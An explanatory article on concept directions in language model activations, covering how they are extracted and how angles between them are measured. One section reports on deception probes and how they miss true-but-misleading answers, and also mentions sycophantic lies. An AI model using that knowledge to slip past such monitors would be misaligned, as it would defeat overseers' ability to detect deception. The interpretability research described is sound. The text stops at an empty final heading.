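# The geometry of concept directions in language models and the memory needed to analyse it

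## What a concept direction is and what it means for two to be distinct

A concept direction is a list of numbers that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as truth, refusal or flattery, inside a language model. The idea belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what the internal numbers of a trained model mean. Researchers use a direction to measure how strongly its concept is present while the model processes a text, and to push the model's output towards or away from the concept. They can also measure the angle between two directions to investigate whether the model represents the concepts separately. Finding and comparing directions can take a laptop or a rack of specialised processors, depending on the model.

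### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and one token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which revises them. Part of each layer, called attention, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "it" can hold information about the noun that "it" refers to. The rest of the layer works on each token's vector separately. The model uses the vectors from the last layer to compute how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next.

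Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. What an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless a layer in between cancels it.

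An activation is a vector of d numbers that represents the state of the residual stream for one token at one layer. The model's design fixes d. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and a d of 4,096, while Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and a d of 8,192. A sentence of twenty tokens therefore produces 640 activations in the 8B model, one per token per layer.

A single entry in an activation need not mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space, and the weights to match, without changing the output. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space, which need not line up with its axes. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three numbers instead of thousands. Someone runs the model on many texts about cats, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from zero to that point is a candidate "cat direction". To score a new activation, one multiplies it by the cat direction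 entry by entry and adds up the products. The activation (1, 0.2, 0.6) scores 1.01, and (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08.

The average activation over texts that contain a concept also includes whatever all texts have in common. The usual way to remove this shared part is to subtract the average activation over texts without the concept, as Northeastern's teaching page *Week 4* explains.

The standard measure of how closely two directions align is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and -1 when they are opposite.

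### Linear representation and superposition

All this assumes that concepts have directions, as the linear representation hypothesis claims. Under this hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and how much of the concept is present as the distance along that direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues trace the idea to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that the step from the word vector for "king" to the one for "queen" roughly matches the step from "man" to "woman".

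The hypothesis is false if it covers every concept, since some models hold the days of the week in a circle. If it covers only some concepts, it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of them. Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and set of data, and one of their cases shows why. A small model of the board game Othello had a direction for who held a square, but researchers first looked for it under the wrong description. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read activations) to tell black stones from white, and the probes were only 62 to 75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers labelled the stones "mine" or "yours" instead.

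A space of d dimensions can hold at most d directions that are all perpendicular to one another, so a 4,096-dimensional space can hold at most 4,096. A language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. Others had speculated about this before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks trained on synthetic data. Researchers still dispute how far it describes large language models.

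The number of almost-perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, but concepts whose directions are not exactly perpendicular interfere with each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon with 72 degrees between neighbours. If two neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1, the reading along the first direction is 1.31 instead of 1, because the second concept adds 0.31. This interference is tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once. In the toy models, the number of features the network kept depended on this sparsity. When all five features were often present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

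*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that when there are more directions than dimensions, at least one pair must overlap. The directions for two concepts may therefore have a cosine above zero because there are too few dimensions, even if the concepts are unrelated in meaning.

### Why it matters: lies and false statements

An engineer might train a probe to detect when a model is lying, but find a direction for false statements instead. The probe would look good in testing because lies are usually false, but it would miss cases where the model says something true in order to mislead.

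*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) illustrates the gap between lying and deceiving with an American court case, Bronston v. United States. An examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He had, but he answered, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." The statement was true, but it gave the impression that he had never had one himself.

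Berger then tested probes on answers of this kind, using 97 questions that each had an honest answer, a false answer and a true but misleading one. The probes had learned from about 6,200 plain statements, half of them true. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe flagged 84% of the false answers and 54% of the misleading ones. On Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, the figures were 84% and 47%.

Those numbers overstate the problem somewhat, because the model processed each answer without its question, and the answers were true statements that misled only as replies. For example, saying that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey is evasive only if the question was what a hippopotamus eats. When Berger included the questions in both training and testing, detection of misleading answers rose to 74% on Llama and 64% on Gemma. The remaining gap could be chance on Llama but was too large for that on Gemma.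 Berger also supplied all the answers, so the test shows how the probes respond to misleading text, which may differ from how they would respond to a model that is trying to mislead.

Probes also flag deception where there is none. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind claims about misaligned models, describes deception probes that often fired on sarcasm, games of "wrong answers only" and actors' lines, where the words are false but nobody is trying to deceive. Training data probably explains much of this. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes and found that developers often present a probe as detecting deception when they have in effect trained it to detect lies. This substitution can be deliberate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers using known falsehoods as a stand-in for deceptive intent, partly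 because they are easier to elicit. Whether this works depends on whether the model represents known falsehood and deceptive intent with one direction or two.

### Four questions in one

Asking whether a "lying" direction and a "false statement" direction are distinct can mean any of four things:

- Do the two vectors differ by more than the error in estimating them?
- Do they carry different information?
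- Can one change without the other?
- Do different computations in the model produce them or use them?

A small cosine between two concept directions helps determine whether they differ by more than estimation error, if we know how large that error is. By itself, it does not show whether the directions carry different information, whether they can change separately, or whether different computations produce them.

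The error in estimating a concept direction can be very large. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 1,036 concepts from synthetic stories, some showing the concept and some its opposite. With 8 stories on each side, two independent estimates of the same direction typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. Each estimate still classified new stories well, so good classification does not guarantee a stable direction. The similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93 with 128 stories on each side, and reached 0.994 between two halves of the full set of 1,000. A cosine similarity of 0.45 between the directions for "lying" and "false statement", each estimated from a handful of examples, may therefore reflect two noisy estimates of the same direction.

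Two vectors can differ by more than sampling noise and still represent the same concept. When Scherbakov and colleagues put the same stories into different prompt formats, the average cosine between the resulting vectors was as low as 0.92 in one model. With so many stories, sampling noise would produce a smaller difference.

Two directions carry different information if a reading along one reveals something about the text that a reading along the other does not. The angle between them does not determine this, because it does not depend on how the activations are distributed. For example, if every false statement in a collection were also hostile, the directions for falsehood and hostility could be perpendicular and their readings would still rise and fall together. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that, in general, one cannot infer whether two readings are statistically independent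 from the fact that their vectors are perpendicular, or infer the angle from independence. Even when activations are spread evenly over a sphere, readings along perpendicular directions depend on each other, because a very high reading along one limits how large the reading along the other can be.

A probe trained on one kind of example can fail on another even when the model does not store the two separately. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes for ordinary kinds of truth did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives the user's answer instead of its own. A single probe trained on all the kinds together worked well on every one, so there was a shared direction that the narrower probes did not capture.

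If two directions are perpendicular, deleting one from an activation leaves the reading along the other unchanged at that layer. Later layers are not linear, however, and can undo the separation. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) showed that perpendicular directions need not be independent under intervention. A better test of independence is to change one direction and measure what else changes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) did this for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. It found that adding a multiple of one direction to the activations (steering) could shift each behaviour without disturbing the others. An engineer needs this kind of evidence to suppress misleading answers while preserving the model's ability to recognise false statements.

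Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a concept can be read from a model's activations and whether the model uses it to produce its output. A probe can establish only the first. Different vectors can also work through largely the same connections inside the model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found an overlap of about 90% in the connections used by refusal vectors whose cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) raises the possibility that perpendicular steering vectors could produce the same behaviour, but neither of the two perpendicular vectors it tested matched the original's performance.

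### GPU memory, ordinary memory and disk

Work on any of these questions starts from activations, and handling them uses GPU memory, ordinary memory and disk. GPU memory, on the graphics processor that runs the model, must hold the weights and whatever the processor is computing at that moment. It is usually the scarcest of the three. Each of the H100 processors on which Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model has 80 gigabytes. Ordinary memory serves the computer's main processor. It is slower but cheaper and usually larger, and a program can move activations there to free GPU memory. Disk is slower again but keeps its contents when the power is off, so researchers use it to store the weights between runs and to save activations for later analysis. Disk space can also run short, and Ying and colleagues took activations from only every fifth layer of their 70-billion-weight models to save computation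 and storage. Comparing two finished vectors takes only kilobytes of memory and can be done on any laptop, but obtaining them requires running the whole model over every text that goes into the averages.

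## How a concept direction is extracted from activations

To extract a concept direction, a researcher writes a contrast set, chooses a token and a layer, records the model's activations there, computes a vector from them, and checks the vector on texts not used to compute it. Different choices in these steps can produce nearly perpendicular directions for the same concept.

### Writing the contrast set

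A contrast set consists of inputs with the concept and inputs without it, ideally alike in every other respect. The extracted direction also reflects any other systematic difference between the two groups.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built contrast sets for 36 behaviours from multiple-choice questions. One question, on preferring small immediate rewards, offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun gave the model this question twice, once followed by the letter for the immediate reward and once by the letter for the delayed one, so the two inputs differ by a single token. Across questions, "A" and "B" must match the behaviour equally often, or the direction will partly represent the difference between the letters.

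In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) put an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" in front of half of 400 general statements. This makes it easy to write contrast sets for hundreds of concepts, but the two groups also differ in whether they contain a role-playing instruction at all. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) instead takes the activation for "Tell me about" plus the concept word and subtracts the average activation for 100 unrelated nouns.

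Prompt wording has a large effect on the extracted direction, even when the questions stay the same. Braun tried seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. For the same behaviour, directions from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, partly because a model computes something different when it is about to write an answer letter than when it has just read one. Yet directions from all seven formats steered about equally well on average, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard with the others. A low cosine similarity between two published directions for "sycophancy" may therefore reflect only a difference in prompt format.

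In Braun's standard format, 100 pairs were enough for most behaviours to give a direction with a cosine of at least 0.9 to the direction from all 500 pairs, and 150 pairs raised the cosine to at least 0.95. These figures are somewhat inflated because the 100 pairs were among the 500. The split-half cosine avoids that overlap by comparing directions from two separate halves of the data.

### Choosing a token and a layer

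The researcher usually keeps the activation of a single token at each layer for each prompt. The last token is the most common choice because attention lets its activation include information from all the earlier tokens.

Davarmanesh and colleagues tested how much the choice of token matters on Llama 3.1 8B. All their prompts ended with the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. When they took activations from the opening marker, they could steer the model towards about 75% of the fears in their collection. With any of the other three tokens, the figure was 9 to 12%. For moods, the closing marker worked better than the opening one, with 99% compared to 73%. Someone who had tried only the closing marker might have concluded that the model had no usable direction for most fears.

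To fix this, they pick the token at each layer that attends most to the instruction. This let them steer 78% of the concepts, compared with 61% for the best single token.

Researchers often choose the layer by convention. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model: layer 21 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 54 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Braun used layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, following earlier work.

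The choice of layer matters because a concept's direction changes from layer to layer. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, followed 17 concepts through 29 models, using 250 pairs of texts for each concept. At every layer, Henry computed the difference between the two groups' average activations and its size relative to the spread within the groups. Peaks in this measure of separation mark the stretches of layers where a concept forms. The average cosine between a concept's directions at the first and last layers of such a stretch was only 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Estimation error alone would have left the cosine at about 0.97, so it does not explain the change.

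Because layers only add to the residual stream, the difference in means at a later layer equals the earlier difference plus the difference in what the layers in between added. A cosine of 0.285 between the earlier and later differences means that the added difference is larger than the earlier one and points mostly in other directions. The early direction may still be present, but only as a small part of a larger difference.

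Henry also tested which layer gives the best probe. Directions from just after a stretch made better probes than those from the peak of separation in 69% of cases. But they did better than directions from other layers at a similar depth only 53% of the time, which is no better than chance. Later layers seem to give better probes in general, and no particular layer stands out. Henry's cosines ignore sign, so a direction that had reversed completely would count as unchanged.

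### Three formulas

Once the activations are recorded, the simplest calculation is to average each group and subtract. Write m₁ for the average activation with the concept and m₀ for the average without it. The difference-in-means direction is

v = m₁ − m₀

A logistic-regression probe is a classifier that turns an activation a into a probability that the concept is present:

p(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

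Here w·a is the activation's score along w, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. To fit the probabilities to the labels, we choose the w and b that maximise the sum of log p(a) over examples with the concept plus the sum of log(1 − p(a)) over examples without it. The fitted w is the concept direction.

The Fisher direction starts from the difference in means and corrects it for how the activations vary within each group:

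w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

S is the within-class covariance, a d-by-d matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each dimension, and its other entries measure how much each pair of dimensions varies together. Multiplying the difference between the group means by the inverse of S gives the direction along which the groups are furthest apart relative to their spread. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression also gives this direction, given enough data.

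A case with two dimensions shows how far the formulas can disagree. Suppose the two group averages differ by (1, 0), so the concept changes only the first dimension. Within each group both dimensions have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8:

S = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

The inverse of S is [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1] divided by 0.36. Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (2.78, −2.22), which points the same way as (1, −0.8). The angle between that direction and (1, 0) is about 39 degrees, and its cosine is 0.78.

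The Fisher direction thus gives a large negative weight to the second dimension, which the concept does not affect. The weight helps because noise that raises the first dimension usually raises the second too, so subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first cancels much of that noise. The group averages are 1 apart along both (1, 0) and the Fisher direction (1, −0.8), but the standard deviation within each group is 1 along (1, 0) and only 0.6 along the Fisher direction. If the groups are normally distributed and equal in size, the best threshold classifies 69% of activations correctly along (1, 0) and 80% along the Fisher direction.

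Computing the Fisher direction requires inverting the covariance matrix, but in a real model a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix estimated from a few hundred texts cannot be inverted, because there are fewer texts than dimensions. The usual fix is to add a constant to each diagonal entry, which pulls the Fisher direction back towards the difference in means. In the example, adding 1 reduces the angle between the two directions from 39 to 22 degrees. Researchers who choose different constants can therefore get different directions from the same data and formula.

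### Separating a concept and locating it

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice between a classifier's weights and the difference in means as the concept's direction depends on what the vector is for. The classifier's weights form a filter, which detects the concept by suppressing signals that interfere with it. The difference in means is a pattern, which describes how activations change when the concept is present. Variation in the data that is unrelated to the concept, which Pahde and colleagues call a distractor, can change the filter's direction without changing the pattern's.

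They prove this for logistic regression and for support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier. If two weight vectors put the group averages equally far apart, training favours the one along which the data vary less. In the example, the second entry of (1, x) is therefore the value that minimises the variance 1 + 1.6x + x², which is x = −0.8. They also show that the units matter. Multiplying a dimension's values by 1,000 multiplies its entry in the difference in means by 1,000 and divides its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by 1,000.

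To see whether this happens in trained networks, Pahde and colleagues tested image classifiers, adding concepts to the images by hand. For example, they put a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions and took the change in each image's activation as the true direction of the timestamp. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on three datasets, the difference in means was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine were, although the support vector machine separated the images better. This test somewhat favours the difference in means, because the "true" direction is itself a difference between activations.

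A more practical test gave similar but less uniform results. Pahde and colleagues trained networks to rely on the timestamp as a shortcut, then retrained them with a penalty for using the timestamp's direction. When every test image carried a timestamp, one network's accuracy was 28% before the correction. Retraining raised it to at most 37% when the direction came from a classifier's weights, and to 69% when it came from the difference in means. The difference in means had almost no advantage on a vision transformer, the tested design closest to a language model's, where accuracy was 73% with that method and 72% with logistic regression.

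Marks and Tegmark (2023) provide some evidence from language models in *The Geometry of Truth*, where the difference in means identified truth directions better than other linear probes did. However, Pahde and colleagues themselves think a classifier may be better for detecting whether a concept is present.

One can also convert a filter into a pattern by multiplying it by the data's covariance matrix. Brain-imaging researchers do this to interpret their classifiers, as in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*. In the two-dimensional example, this multiplication turns (1, −0.8) back into a multiple of (1, 0).

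Papers do not always group the methods for extracting a concept direction in the same way. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) classes support vector machines and the difference in means as methods based on geometry, and puts logistic regression in another category. Under Pahde and colleagues' account, support vector machines belong with logistic regression.

### Checking the direction

The researcher then scores texts that were not used to compute the direction and checks whether those with the concept score higher. The texts need to be new because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two small groups. Braun found that the Fisher direction cleanly separated the two groups even for behaviours that were hard to steer, but measured this on the same 1,000 activations used to compute the direction. Those activations had 4,096 dimensions, so some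 direction would split them perfectly however they were labelled.

A direction can pass the test on new texts and still be of little use for steering. Braun steered Llama 2 7B on 500 new questions for each behaviour, and about a third of the time the model became less likely to give the intended answer. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

Each pair of inputs gives a difference in activations, and the difference-in-means direction is the average of these differences. Braun measured how well the pairs agreed by taking the cosine between each difference and the average. Behaviours with higher cosines had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

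The lengths of the vectors are consistent with this, since differences that point in many directions partly cancel when averaged. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, a typical individual difference was about twice as long as the average vector. For the hardest, it was more than four times as long. If all the individual differences had equal length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and 0.25 between the individual differences and the average vector. Even for the easiest behaviours, therefore, no single direction fitted every example closely.

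This predictor works for comparing behaviours within one prompt format, but it can mislead across formats. In some formats, Braun put an instruction to show the behaviour before one prompt of each pair and an instruction to avoid it before the other. The individual differences then agreed much more closely, so ten pairs were often enough for a stable vector, but steering did not improve. The differences probably agreed because they all contained the contrast between the two kinds of instruction.

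### Recursive Feature Machines and sparse autoencoders

All three formulas rely on a linear model of the data. A Recursive Feature Machine instead fits a nonlinear predictor and then extracts a direction from it. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied this method to language models in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), and *Science* published the work in 2026.

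The machine begins with kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new activation from the labels of similar activations in the training data. At each training activation, it computes the gradient g, the vector that shows in which direction the prediction rises fastest. It then averages the products of these gradients into a d-by-d matrix:

M = average of g gᵀ

Directions in which the prediction changes a lot have large values in M. The machine then fits the regression again, using M to give those directions more weight when it measures how similar two activations are. After several rounds, the concept direction is the top eigenvector of M, the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive. If the predictor were linear, every gradient would equal its weight vector w, and the procedure would return w.

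Beaglehole and colleagues looked for 512 concepts of five kinds: fears, areas of expertise, moods, favourite places and personas. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, 100 prompts with a concept and 100 without it were enough to train the machine. The researchers report that the directions carried over between human languages. Detectors built on these directions recognised hallucinations and toxic content more accurately than models that judged the output text.

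The Recursive Feature Machine's own contribution to this success is harder to determine. When Davarmanesh and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, it steered 49% of the 512 concepts with the token that Beaglehole and colleagues had used, and 78% with a better choice of token. They then replaced the yes-or-no labels with a measure of the token's attention to the instruction, and success rose above 90%. The new labels also improved ordinary linear regression, but the Recursive Feature Machine still did best overall.

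A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without a contrast set, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then infer what a dictionary entry might stand for from the texts in which it is active. This can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, but a particular concept may have no entry of its own or be spread over several. Radhakrishnan, speaking to MIT News, compared unsupervised methods in general to fishing for a single species with a big net. Each entry has two vectors, one for measuring how active it is and one for rebuilding the activation. These may not be parallel, so anyone comparing entries has to specify which vector they mean.

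### What to hold fixed before comparing two directions

Suppose a second concept shifts the group averages in the two-dimensional example by (0, 1), with the same covariance as before. The difference-in-means directions for the two concepts are then perpendicular, with a cosine of 0. The Fisher directions are (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), with a cosine of −0.98. The concepts therefore look unrelated by one method and almost opposite by the other, even though the activations are the same. One response is to use the Mahalanobis cosine, which takes the covariance into account when measuring the angle.

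At a minimum, both directions should come from the same formula, with the same constant added to the covariance and the same scaling of the activations. They should also come from the same model version, layer and token position. The prompts should share a format, because in Braun's work changing the format alone could lower the cosine between directions for the same behaviour to 0.07.

An eigenvector has no natural sign, so the method also needs a convention for choosing one. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) chooses each vector's sign so that texts with the concept score higher, and scales the vector to length 1. Length doesn't affect the cosine between two vectors, but flipping the sign of one would make two similar concepts look like opposites.

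Two concept directions can also be similar only because they share a baseline, the average activation that is subtracted from each concept's average. Suppose a researcher uses neutral texts as the baseline for both lying and flattery, and the three averages are equally far apart. They form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5, even though the averages for lying and flattery are no closer to each other than to the neutral average. A baseline near the middle of many concepts reduces this effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used an average over 100 nouns as its baseline, and the cosines between its directions for 500 concepts averaged only 0.03.

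## Measuring the angle between two directions

The cosine between two concept directions depends on how the dimensions of the space are weighted, and a model's outputs don't necessarily determine the weights. The Euclidean cosine weights every dimension equally. The causal inner product and the Mahalanobis cosine take their weights from a covariance matrix, so two directions with a strongly negative Euclidean cosine can have a strongly positive cosine under either of them.

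### The Euclidean cosine

For two vectors u and v, the Euclidean cosine is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Here u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u, the square root of u·u. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 0.96. Changing the length of either vector does not change the cosine, but changing the units of one dimension does, because larger entries count for more in both the sum and the lengths.

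### Same outputs, different cosines

A language model's last layer produces a context vector, λ, for the text so far. Each token in the vocabulary has a fixed token vector, γ, called its unembedding. In its final step, the model scores each token by the product λ·γ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Now multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix A, and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A. The two changes cancel:

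(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λ·γ

For example, let two token vectors be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0, and let the context vector be (2, 3). The scores are 2 and 3. If A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the token vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their cosine rises to 0.71. The context vector becomes (2, 1), so the scores are still 2 and 3 and the predictions don't change.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the training objective depends only on the model's output probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one version to the other. However, according to *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), the representations of two models with the same output probabilities can differ only by an invertible linear map, provided their vectors span the whole space.

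Whatever determines which version training produces may have little to do with meaning. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) analysed this for simple linear models in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*. In some models the cosines were not unique, and in others they depended on the regularization, the penalty that keeps weights small during training. Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that normalizing the vectors removes the freedom that allows different versions.

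Token vectors can also be changed without a matrix while keeping the model's probabilities the same. Adding the same vector to all of them raises or lowers every score by the same amount, which the softmax ignores. Nielsen and Grivas (2026) use this to prove a stronger result in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, an ICML workshop paper. For any two different token vectors, there is another model with identical probabilities in which their cosine is 1, and another in which it is −1. In the example, adding (1, −2) to both token vectors gives (2, −2) and (1, −1), which point the same way. Adding (−0.5, −0.5) instead makes them point in opposite directions.

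The theorem covers the token vectors of a model with a softmax output, but not context vectors or the activations inside the model. The added vector does not change the difference between two token vectors, such as "queen" minus "king", because it cancels in the subtraction. The matrix A can still change the angles between such differences.

Centring the token vectors on their average removes the freedom to add a vector, but *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) shows that two tokens with a low cosine can still both be likely after the same text. Giving all the vectors the same length does not guarantee a link between cosine and probability either. Cosines can be used to find which rankings of tokens the model can produce, but Nielsen and Grivas need the cosines between all the differences of token vectors to do this. The rankings do not determine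 the cosines, because A changes the cosines without changing any ranking.

### How far this applies to the residual stream

Most concept directions come from activations in the middle of the model. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a test for whether a measurement of these activations is meaningful. If two sets of weights compute the same function but give different values for a quantity, that quantity is a property of the weights, not of the function.

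Inside attention, the cosines between vectors can change without changing what the model computes. An attention head determines how much one token draws on another by multiplying a query vector by a key vector. Transforming all the queries by a matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves this product the same, just as with context and token vectors. The method many current models use to encode word order restricts which matrices are allowed, but not enough to fix the angles. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them, so Yao and colleagues note that it can discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function.

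The same change does not affect the residual stream, so it does not undermine cosines measured there. Transforming the residual stream itself without changing the outputs is harder, because Llama and many other models divide each activation by its length before passing it to a layer. Rotating the whole space, weights included, leaves the outputs unchanged because a rotation preserves lengths. A general matrix changes some lengths more than others, and adjusting the weights applied to the activation cannot undo this. Rotations also preserve angles, so the cosine between two residual-stream directions is not arbitrary in the way that cosines between token vectors are.

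That makes the angle a definite fact about one trained model. Yao and colleagues argue that broader claims, such as that models of this type represent two concepts separately, require showing that the angle is stable across training runs. Even for one model, the angle can be a poor measure of how two concepts are related if it gives equal weight to dimensions that differ greatly in importance.

### The causal inner product

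Park and colleagues begin with what a right angle ought to mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not, because a word cannot undergo both. A causal inner product is one that makes every pair of separable concepts perpendicular. It has the form

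⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv

where M is a d-by-d matrix, and dividing by the lengths measured in the same way gives a cosine.

Finding M from the definition would require reliable directions for an impractical number of concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that if we draw a token at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept is nearly independent of its value for a separable one. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, hardly helps us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption applies only to the vocabulary list, and the two concepts could easily be correlated in ordinary text.

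The derivation uses two vectors for each concept. For a concept W, γ_W is the shared difference between token vectors, such as "queen" minus "king". The other vector, λ_W, is the change to a context vector that makes W more likely and leaves separable concepts alone. Park and colleagues prove that under a causal inner product λ_W = Mγ_W. For a separable concept Z, the assumption about random tokens then becomes

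γ_Wᵀ M Cov(γ) M γ_Z = 0

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors over the vocabulary. If M is the inverse of Cov(γ), the middle of this expression collapses to M, leaving γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0, which is the condition that W and Z are perpendicular. This gives a formula that needs no concept directions at all:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Other matrices also satisfy the conditions, which leave d numbers free. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, so they take the simplest option.

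The matrix A does not change this inner product, because the covariance changes along with the vectors. If the covariance in the earlier example starts as the identity matrix, the transformation changes it to [2, 1; 1, 1], whose inverse is [1, −1; −1, 2]. The product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) under that inverse is again 0. In practice, researchers often multiply the centred token vectors by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), a step called whitening, and then use the ordinary cosine. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) does this to study bilingual concepts.

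Park and colleagues tested the idea on 27 concepts in a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion weights. Most were grammatical or semantic relations between pairs of words, and four were pairs of languages. Every concept had a consistent direction except the relation between a thing and its part. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product.

They also used the formula to build vectors for steering. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding enough of the male-to-female vector put "queen" first and pushed "king" out of the top five. The same vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making "King" more likely relative to "king", so it changed gender but not capitalization.

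The right angles are weaker evidence than they seem because, according to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. The pairs that were not perpendicular are more informative, since chance would not produce their pattern. Verb concepts overlapped with one another, and capitalization overlapped with every language pair except French and Spanish, which have similar rules for capital letters.

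*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) provides some independent support. It trained sparse autoencoders on token vectors and found that the learned features had no coherent meaning without whitening, at least in the examples it shows.

A larger test gave evidence against the causal inner product. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tried to transfer concept directions from one language to another in 17 models and four language pairs. The plain method finds the rotation that best maps one language's vectors onto the other's. Their alternative first whitens both sets of vectors, using each language's token covariance. If the causal geometry captures meaning, whitening should bring the transferred direction closer to the true one.

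A covariance matrix consists of a set of perpendicular axes and a variance along each, so Acharya and colleagues also built fake matrices with the real variances but random axes. Whitening with the real matrix beat the plain method in 50.3% of cases, and whitening with the fake ones beat it in 51.0% (p = 0.95 for the difference), so using the real axes made no detectable difference. Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit from whitening comes from spectral regularization, which means damping the high-variance axes regardless of what they represent.

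However, the test had little chance of detecting a difference, because neither version improved the cosine with the true direction by more than about 0.001 on average. Acharya and colleagues added a constant of 0.1 to the diagonal of each covariance matrix, and if that is large compared with the variances, both versions are close to the plain method. The experiment also tests whether whitening helps translation between languages, and the causal inner product could make separable concepts perpendicular without helping translation.

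They also found that in all 17 models, difference-in-means directions from the last layer's activations lay disproportionately along the low-variance axes of the token covariance. In the four models where they checked, differences between token vectors lay disproportionately along the high-variance axes. Concepts therefore seem to be arranged differently in activations than in token vectors, and a covariance taken from the vocabulary may be the wrong one for comparing directions in activations. Park and colleagues made no claim about intermediate layers.

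### The Mahalanobis cosine

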